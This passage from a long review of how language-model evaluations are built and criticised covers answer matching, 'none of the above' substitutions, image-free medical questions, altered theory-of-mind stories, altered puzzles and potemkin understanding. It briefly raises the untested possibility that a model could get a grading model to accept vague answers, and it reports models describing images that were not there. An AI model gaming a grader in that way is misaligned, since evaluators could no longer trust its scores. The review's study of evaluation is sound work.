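The obvious remedy is to withhold the options. Until recently this made grading slow, because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model answers freely and a second model checks whether its response means the same as the official answer. This is easier than the more usual practice of having a language model judge a response without the official answer, because the grader doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

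They tested the method on hard mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check free answers. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 when grading without the official answer and 0.98 with it. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, and in 85% of its errors it gave credit when the free answer was wrong. On two science and general-knowledge benchmarks, where people checked the answers, recent matchers agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other.

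When the format changed, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20%, and the best model scored about 60%. Across the two benchmarks, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while several open models, including R1-Distill Llama 70B, fell.

Answer matching doesn't suit every question. Many stems make sense only with their options ("Which of the following..."). Filtering for questions with one definite answer removed more than half of them and left a larger share from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept vague answers.

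Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions. The average score of twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Because they kept all the questions, part of this drop probably comes from questions that have more than one defensible answer when the options are missing. On news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a smaller gap between scores with and without options for strong models. The gap averaged 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

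Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the models to reconstruct each stem from its options. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, did so for 26.8% of questions. Each model had between 56% and 71% of questions that it answered correctly with the full text but could not reconstruct. Recovering the question, whether by memory or inference, therefore can't account for most of the correct answers. The result doesn't rule out cues like the odd one out, which a model can use without knowing the question.

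### When the right option is "none of the other answers"

Withholding the options from an exam changes the task. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the multiple-choice format but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. For example, a model that infers that a patient needs only reassurance should, in theory, choose the new option when "Reassurance" is missing.

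All six models did worse. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57, and o3-mini went from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Both versions required the same medical reasoning, so Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models depend on familiar answer patterns.

That conclusion is safe only if the substitution makes no difference to someone who reasons properly, and there is good evidence that it makes questions harder for people. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* reports that nearly all published studies find such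 versions harder. Bedi and colleagues did not test people on their questions. The students lost about 20 points, more than either reasoning model and about half as much as Llama-3.3-70B, but the comparison is rough because they answered different questions.

One reason for the difficulty is that exams usually ask for the best option, and removing it leaves a second-best one that may be tempting. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Without "a fetus" among the options, "an embryo" looks reasonable. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that language models choose whichever option is least wrong, which is roughly what people are normally expected to do in an exam.

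In Tam and colleagues' experiment, 28 models scored 30% to 50% lower on MMLU when "None of the above" was correct, but about as well as usual when it was one of the wrong options, so the phrase itself didn't cause the drop. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer first and then find that none of the options matches it.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions of this type raised its score when "None of the above" was correct from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. The model had probably not learned much about the subjects, so much of the original drop in score must have come from a bias against choosing "None of the above". But its score when "None of the above" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so some of the improvement came from choosing that option more often. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs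 on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found a substantial drop in scores when no option was correct.

### Image questions without the image

Some medical questions come with a scan or photograph, which researchers can remove just as they remove a stem. For *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers removed the images from questions in two medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Many of these questions describe the patient in words, so a good doctor could presumably answer some of them without the picture too.

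The researchers therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) also removed the images from six benchmarks and tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This figure includes lucky guesses. One benchmark has only yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with the images could keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. A stronger result came from a small text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It beat radiologists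 by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark.

GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. In the second case, models often described an image that didn't exist and reasoned from it. Experiments that tell a model to guess may therefore underestimate how much it can get from the text.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On one of them, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that the filter exaggerates the problem, since it also removes easy questions and questions a model guessed correctly, and keeps those whose text points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks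 on two of the three benchmarks, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The benefit of the image also varies widely by subject, from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026).

To find out what a model does when it has the image, Gu and colleagues replaced all the distractors in the 175 questions with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score dropped from 37.7% to 20%, so its earlier success had depended on the original set of options. With the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Unrelated distractors are easier to rule out, which explains at least part of the rise, but a model that depended mainly on clues in the original options should have done worse without them.

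For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues kept the text but replaced the image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as evidence that models associate particular images with particular answers instead of interpreting the images, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. But a model that ignored the image would have repeated its original answers, so it could have scored at most 17%.

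## Familiar stories and puzzles with one fact changed

Researchers can change the deciding fact in a text as well as in a picture. They take a kind of story or riddle that probably appears many times in a model's training data, alter one detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and see whether the model's answer changes. Many of these stories come from child psychology, where they test "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want.

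### What the false-belief test shows in a child

In the unexpected-contents task, a child learns that a crayon box holds sweets and then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. The right answer is crayons. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and then Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back, and the right answer is the basket. Psychologists call both tasks false-belief tests because the other person believes something the child knows is untrue.

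A typical three-year-old fails both tests by describing the real situation, answering "sweets" or "the box". Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, explain that people have to hold back their own belief about reality to predict what the character will do. A child who says "crayons" has done this and avoided an error that young children really make, so psychologists take the answer as evidence that the child understands that someone can be mistaken.

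### Forty new stories and their controls

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 newly written stories, 20 of each type, to reduce the chance that a model had already seen them. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes a sentence in which Sam phones a friend and says what the bag she has found is full of. The right word is "chocolate". A second sentence, in which Sam opens the bag, checks that the model can identify what it really contains.

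With the original stories, GPT-4 solved 95% of the tasks and davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, solved 90%. But a test-taker could pass without tracking anyone's beliefs, by assuming that the main character was wrong. Kosinski therefore revised the stories and added three controls to each, in which the character has no false belief. In the popcorn story's controls, Sam looks into the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin she believes tells her what is inside. The false-belief story and its three controls each have a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve one task, a model had to correctly complete all 16 sentences across these eight stories.

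The revised stories reduced davinci-003's score to 60%, and the controls reduced it to 20%. GPT-4 still solved 75%, which Kosinski compares with the average six-year-old's performance in earlier studies. Those children heard different stories and usually faced more lenient scoring, so the comparison is loose. Requiring 16 correct answers per task also penalizes occasional slips. A test-taker who gets each answer right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 44% of the tasks, so some of davinci-003's fall may come from the stricter scoring. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 must have gotten about 98% of individual answers right.

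This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't relying on the rule that characters are always wrong. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that the controls address simple heuristics but want researchers to also rule out other explanations, such as associative learning.

### A bag that Sam can see into

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of the original stories in four ways each. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out. After every change, GPT-3.5 still favoured the answer that fits the unaltered story.

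| Change to the story | Right answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% "chocolate" |
| Sam cannot read | Sam can't tell | 98% "chocolate" |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | Popcorn | 97% "chocolate" |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% "chocolate" |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | The box | 94% the first container |
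| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around the room | The box | 97% the basket |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | The box | 97% the basket |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The box | 99% the basket |

These figures come from sentences about what the character "believes" or "thinks", and other wordings sometimes gave better results. When the sentence about the transparent bag said that Sam was delighted and loved eating..., GPT-3.5 rated "popcorn" more likely than "chocolate", by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported an error there too, but later found that an accidental double space in the story had changed the answer to "chocolate".

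Kosinski objects that eight hand-picked failures are weak evidence of how often a model fails. Ullman answers that some failures should count for more than they do in an average. A machine that correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then can't do 213 × 261 scores about 99%, but it has evidently not learned to multiply. His argument is reasonable if the failures follow a pattern, and a larger test suggests that at least one of them does. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) reports that Shapira and colleagues, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, gave models a set of stories about transparent containers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% right, while guessing between the two foods would give about 50%.

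### Why this is not the child's mistake

GPT-3.5 and three-year-olds make opposite errors, though both look like a failure to understand beliefs. The table shows their answers to the popcorn story when the bag is opaque and when it is transparent.

| | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| What Sam believes | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| A child who answers with what is really there | Popcorn (wrong) | Popcorn (right) |
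| GPT-3.5 | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |

When the bag is opaque, Sam has only the label to go on, so her belief is false. A young child who simply reports reality gets this wrong by naming the real contents. When the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, so the same habit gives the right answer. GPT-3.5 gives the contents named on the label both times. In the transparent case, it attributes a false belief to Sam that she has no reason to hold, a mistake the child would not make. The question about Mark shows the same difference. The child would say that Mark will look in the box, because the cat is there, while GPT-3.5 says he will look in the basket, even though he emptied it himself.

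The classic false-belief question was designed to detect a child's failure to attribute false beliefs to other people. It can't detect GPT-3.5's error, which is attributing them too readily, because a system that does this still answers the question correctly.

Strachan and colleagues found a similar case in a test of tactless remarks. In one story, Jill has just bought some curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and in every story of this kind the correct answer is that the speaker did not know. The open model LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on this test, although it was the weakest of the three main models across all the tests. After varying how likely the speaker was to know, the researchers concluded that its advantage was illusory and possibly came from a bias towards answering that people didn't know.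 GPT-4 did badly on the original question because it usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers instead asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, it was right every time.

Not every model errs towards attributing false beliefs to characters. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a set of reworded Sally-and-Anne stories. Some questions are about a character with a false belief, and others are about a character with a true one.

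| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, as a young child does. As OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reasoned for longer, it got better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, so its average stayed at about 64%. A researcher who asked only the classic question about false beliefs would conclude that more reasoning had almost perfected the model's grasp of beliefs. More reasoning does not always cause this trade-off. The related model o1 scored above 95% on false beliefs at every level of reasoning effort, and its score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% as the effort increased.

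### What the models miss, and whether people miss it too

Kosinski suggests that a model could fail the transparent-bag story simply because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by adding a few words at a time to 14 such stories and asking GPT-4 to complete each version 20 times. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam".

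| Added or changed wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The container is one "that anyone can see inside of" | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the word was probably not the obstacle. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it holds. The last version nearly states what Anna believes, so a high score there is not very impressive, though it does show that GPT-4 wasn't answering with the label regardless of the story. Kosinski's results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Pi and colleagues also used, fit this explanation. That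 model completed the sentence with "popcorn" 88.5% of the time when Sam opened the bag and looked inside. It could apparently take account of what a character saw when the story said the character looked inside, but answered with the label when it had to infer this.

Anyone who concludes from such failures that models lack theory of mind also assumes that people would find the alterations trivial. Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of them. The same researchers had found that people were almost perfect on the ordinary false-belief stories. The researchers suggest that both people and models may have followed the familiar script or overlooked the physical details.

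*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, by Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), takes this result seriously, even though Ullman had earlier called the alterations trivial. The human result weakens the claim that anyone with a theory of mind would pass, but the paper adds that the models still did significantly worse than the people.

Hu and colleagues give other reasons why an altered story may not be a pure test of beliefs. It has more details to track, it may require knowledge of physics, and its wording can mislead. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, which suggests that somebody is about to be confused, but the engineer's boss then tells her to ignore the label. Readers normally assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, and companies train chatbots to be cooperative readers, so a chatbot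 may give the label too much weight.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Researchers often treat these two questions as one. In the mirror test, an animal with a mark on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by reaching for the mark. An engineer could program a robot to pass this test by touching its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals. Hu and colleagues want tests of theory of mind to address the second question. Their standard is stricter than Millière and Rathkopf's, since a method could work on every story and still be unlike the human one.

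### Signs that models do track beliefs

Evidence about how a model reaches its answers has to come partly from inside the model. Hu and colleagues cite work by Jamali and colleagues, who found that language models' internal states carry information about whether a character's belief is true or false. That finding doesn't show that the models use the information. Prakash and colleagues addressed this problem in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) by altering the internal states of Llama-3-70B-Instruct while it processed very simple stories. In these stories, two characters each change something, sometimes without the other seeing.

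They found that the model attaches a kind of serial number to each character, object and state as it reads. When a question asks what a character believes about an object, the model uses their numbers to find the matching state, then retrieves the word for it. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model forms a further link between them and uses it to add what the observed character did to the observer's beliefs. When they changed these internal signals, the answers changed as this account predicts. A rule such as "the character is always wrong" would not need this machinery. But they studied only one model and stories of a fixed form, so the finding doesn't rule out shortcuts in other models or in richer stories.

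Newer models also do better on the altered stories. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still describes models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini as brittle under simple changes, but De Haan and colleagues tested later ones, including GPT-5, a Claude model and DeepSeek-R1. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a model may have learned the answers from them. Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away", because a model can be trained on each published failure without changing how it solves the task. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote two new items for each of seven alterations.

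With reasoning on, Claude earned full marks on every item for five of the alterations, including the transparent container with a false label. With reasoning off, it earned 70% of the marks on the same items. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed there were shoes in the box, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, and doubt that it gives them a new ability.

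In the other two alterations, somebody moves an object between transparent containers or from the top of one thing to the top of another. Every model did badly on both. GPT-5 earned partial credit for the transparent containers, and the other models earned no credit for either alteration. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. Claude's reasoning included the phrase "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

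De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they can't picture the scene, though the failure also looks like a clear case of recalling the familiar story. A person who imagines the room realises that Adu will immediately see the flower. The models passed the items with a transparent labelled container, which also depend on what a character can see. In those stories, though, the character is already looking at the container, and Pi and colleagues had found that looking was one of the steps GPT-4 tended to miss. It is also debatable whether Claude's answer was wrong, because someone who expects a flower to be on the chest may well look there first, even if they notice it elsewhere a second later. De Haan and colleagues didn't test their items on people, so it's unclear how many would have given the intended answer.

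### Logic puzzles with the usual answer removed

Well-known logic puzzles have stock answers too. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 of these puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* and wrote 149 altered versions, changing a number or condition so that the stock answer no longer applied.

In the usual version of one puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle. Each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The ants can set off in eight equally likely ways and avoid a collision in only two, when all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide and the answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4 and set out the calculation for the usual version.

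Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this "phantom recall". Unlike in ordinary contamination, the model can't have memorised the answer, because the altered question is new. It has apparently learned to associate ants, a triangle and the word "randomly" with a particular solution. This shortcut still gives the right answer when someone rewords the original puzzle, such as by replacing the ants with beetles or changing the opening sentence, but it fails when someone changes the condition that made the solution correct. Changing a condition so that the answer changes is therefore a much better check for this kind of shortcut than rewording a familiar question.

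The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. With 149 questions, the differences among the top three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between o3 and GPT-4o could not. GPT-4o solved only three versions that o3 missed, while o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed. The commercial models date from October 2024 to May 2025, so these scores may not apply to current ones.

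A prompt that told the model to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and check its answer raised the open models' scores slightly, by 5 to 10 percentage points.

It is harder to say how many of the errors came from recalling the original puzzle. The most direct measure would be the share of wrong answers that match the original solution, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead classify the faults in individual reasoning steps, such as unsupported assumptions and conclusions drawn from too little evidence. They do give some persuasive examples of recall. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they will be dead. When the three years were changed to three days, models still chose the lions and explained that they would be dead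 or too weak to hurt him. A lion can survive much longer than three days without food, so the models had kept the old explanation after it stopped being true.

The same riddle also shows a weakness of the benchmark. The intended answer is the first room, because it is now "full of fireplace of raging fires" and a fire in a fireplace is safe, but a careful person might not take that from such a garbled phrase. The ant puzzle has a similar problem, because an ant can't pick "randomly" when there is only one direction. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", as many people would if they took the wording for a mistake. In another altered riddle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain "without getting a single fur wet", and the only answer marked correct is that the dog is bald.

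Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that models do significantly worse than humans on the altered puzzles, but they report no human scores. The three people in their study graded the models' answers. People do make the same type of mistake. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many people answered "two" even though they knew that the ark was Noah's. Given this finding and Strachan and colleagues' result on the altered false-belief stories, a stock answer to an altered question doesn't show that someone lacks the concept, because they may just not have read closely. A fair comparison would give the same 149 puzzles to people who know the originals and ask them to read carefully.

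### School problems with new numbers and irrelevant facts

Changing school math problems causes less argument about wording, because a program can put new names and numbers into a problem and calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Models' scores varied from one version of the set to the next, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns seen in training.

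Chance accounts for some of the variation. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem, whatever the numbers in it. Its score on a set of 100 problems will typically vary by about three percentage points either way, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets will usually differ by about 13 points. The spread would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and always failed others. A wide range of scores is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on familiar numbers. A lower average on the new versions is better evidence, but only if their arithmetic is no harder than in the originals.

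Another experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* is less open to this criticism. The researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five and answered 185. All the models' scores fell on problems of this kind, in the worst case by about 65%, far more than chance could explain. The models applied a rule of using every number, which usually works because school problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need.

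## Concepts defined correctly and applied wrongly

Altering a familiar puzzle tests whether a model notices the change, which can depend more on careful reading than on understanding the concept behind the puzzle. Another approach is to ask the model plain questions that require it to use a concept it has just explained.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a short poem, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting...", to rhyme with a first line ending in "out". It chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. They call such failures "potemkins", after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers, and that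 exams designed for people may therefore not work on models.

### Interpretations, keystones and potemkins

The formal version of the argument starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation, f, is a function that marks each string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.

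A keystone is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but differs from f* on at least one other string. Each such string is a potemkin.

The table shows this for the haiku, using three invented candidates. One interprets the concept correctly, and another is the person who believes the syllable pattern is 5-8-5. The third accepts the correct definition but calls a poem a haiku if its middle line is the longest when printed.

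| String | Correct (f*) | Human error: 5-8-5 | Non-human: right definition, poems judged by printed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | valid | invalid | valid |
| A 5-7-5 poem with the longest line in the middle | valid | invalid | valid |
| A 5-8-5 poem with the longest line in the middle | invalid | valid | valid |
| A 5-7-5 poem with the shortest line in the middle | valid | invalid | invalid |

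Judging a line's syllable count by its printed length is a shortcut, because lines with more syllables usually take up more space. It fails on a middle line like "I go up to a big bed", which has seven syllables but is shorter in print than the five-syllable "Thoughtless neighbours shout".

Suppose the only mistake people make about haiku is to think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5. Then any single row of the table is a keystone, because a person who makes that mistake gets every row wrong. An examiner who asks only for the definition will catch this person but pass the third candidate, who gets the last two rows wrong and so has two potemkins.

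### When a keystone works on a model

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid way to test models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the paper's abstract treats it as necessary. An examiner who used the 5-8-5 poem as the keystone would have caught both mistaken candidates, even though no person has the third candidate's interpretation.

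A keystone S works on models as long as no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f* on all of it:

for every f in F_l, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Models could therefore make many mistakes that people never make and still fail the exam. A single potemkin shows only that one keystone failed on one model. A different or longer set of questions might still work, especially if the examiner chose it to catch models' usual errors. Whether those errors differ from people's is a separate, empirical question.

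The definition also doesn't allow for slips. An interpretation that differs from f* on a single string is wrong, so the definition, taken literally, implies that a poet who once miscounts a syllable doesn't understand haiku. In practice, one has to ignore slips and look for the underlying ability, as in the distinction between performance and competence. However, the experiments measure error rates, which include slips.

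A model that contradicts itself is a harder case. If completing a poem counts as marking it valid, GPT-4o marked the version with "soft" as valid when it filled the blank and as invalid when it judged the rhyme, so no single function f of the string can give both answers. One fix is to let f depend on the task as well as the string, so that a model has one interpretation for writing and another for judging. Another is to let f return a probability, since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Either fix requires a new definition of passing a keystone, and a model that passes by judging might not pass by writing.

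### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a definition as the keystone for each concept. Seven models each defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

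- In classification, they said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the games. For the biases, the models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- In generation, they wrote an instance that met extra conditions, for example one about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
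- In editing, they changed an example so that it became a true or false instance, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Across all the models it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classification, but the figures for its seven models average 0.55.)

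These three numbers are on different scales. A model that guesses on a yes/no question will be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 stand for pure guessing. This is reasonable, because a model that knows 45% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 27.5% wrong, and doubling that gives 0.55, the share it guessed. But the doubling makes classification look like the task with the most errors, when it had the fewest. The plain error rates are about 27% for classification and 40% each for generation and editing. At least one online critique of the paper gives about 20% for generation and editing because it mistakenly halves all three columns, when the researchers had doubled only the classification column.

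### Where the errors come from

The averages hide large differences between subjects. This table gives plain error rates, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were fairly good at recognising examples but very bad at constructing them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every construction task. Some of these tasks demand much more than knowing the concept. One asked for a three-by-three game with no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone who fully understands Pareto optimality might need several attempts with pencil and paper to construct such a game.

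In some prompts, one of the conditions as printed could require a symmetric game in which no number appears twice, even across the two players. This is impossible, because payoffs in a symmetric game depend only on the strategies and not on who plays them, so two players who choose the same strategy receive the same payoff. The problem affects at most one of the nine game theory concepts, but it shows that a model can fail to meet the conditions even if it understands the concept.

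Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, because a program could check them. Giving the three subjects equal weight would lower the editing error rate from 40% to about 35%.

The results for psychological biases are the reverse. Models usually wrote convincing examples of a bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in either generation or editing. But the models disagreed with the official labels on about a third of the Reddit posts. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is private and guards her phone. The question is whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people act mainly from selfish motives. Three psychologists labelled each post for two biases, and the majority view became the official label. The paper doesn't report how often the three agreed, so it isn't clear how many of the models' errors were on posts that experts would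 also disagree about.

The results for DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, give some reason to doubt the labels on the Reddit posts. R1 had the lowest error rate in classifying games, 9%, where the right answer can be proved. On the Reddit posts its error rate was 41%, tied with Qwen2-VL for the highest. R1 might understand games better than it understands people, but ambiguous posts would produce the same pattern. The doubling is also harder to justify for the posts, because a model that always answered "no" could be right more than 50% of the time if most posts did not show the bias in question.

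### People who can recite a definition

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the tasks. They say the tasks are not too hard, based on their own reading of the models' errors, and they give examples chosen to show mistakes that people wouldn't make. In one, GPT-4o states that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then fails to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would work. In another, it explains what an uncle is and then misjudges whether a small family includes an uncle and his nephew.

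Few people who can state these rules would get those questions wrong. But the benchmark's 32 concepts don't include triangles or uncles. They do include accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants) and synesis (making words agree by meaning instead of grammar). Much of the argument depends on how well students who have learned those definitions would do on ten examples of each, which is hard to guess.

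A definition is a keystone only if nobody can state it while misunderstanding the concept. Many students can recite that in a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing strategy alone, yet can't find the equilibrium of a simple game, which is why teachers set exercises as well as asking for definitions. Such a student agrees with the correct interpretation, f*, on the definition but differs from it elsewhere, and the student's interpretation belongs to F_h, the set of human interpretations. By the paper's terms, the definition is then not a keystone, and a model that makes the same errors doesn't have potemkin understanding.

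A definition is an even weaker test for a language model. Textbooks and encyclopaedias repeatedly define named concepts, so a model can reproduce a definition from memory.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say one might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they ran a simulation with larger keystones, containing the definition and up to four correct classifications. A model counted as understanding the concept if it then got ten more classifications right. In the conference version, the share of concepts understood in this sense rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which the researchers call a modest gain.

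Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A person who gets 95% of such questions right would meet it only 60% of the time, and a score of 0.40 corresponds to about 91% accuracy. The models' errors are also concentrated in certain concepts. If the models had been equally likely to err on every question, with their overall accuracy of about 73%, they would have met the standard only about 4% of the time, and adding questions to the keystone would not have helped. Some of the difference arises because the simulation leaves out models that did no better than chance. How a model applies a concept in a few cases is therefore some evidence of how it will apply it in the next ones, as it is for people, but four cases are far from conclusive.

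### Models that reject their own examples

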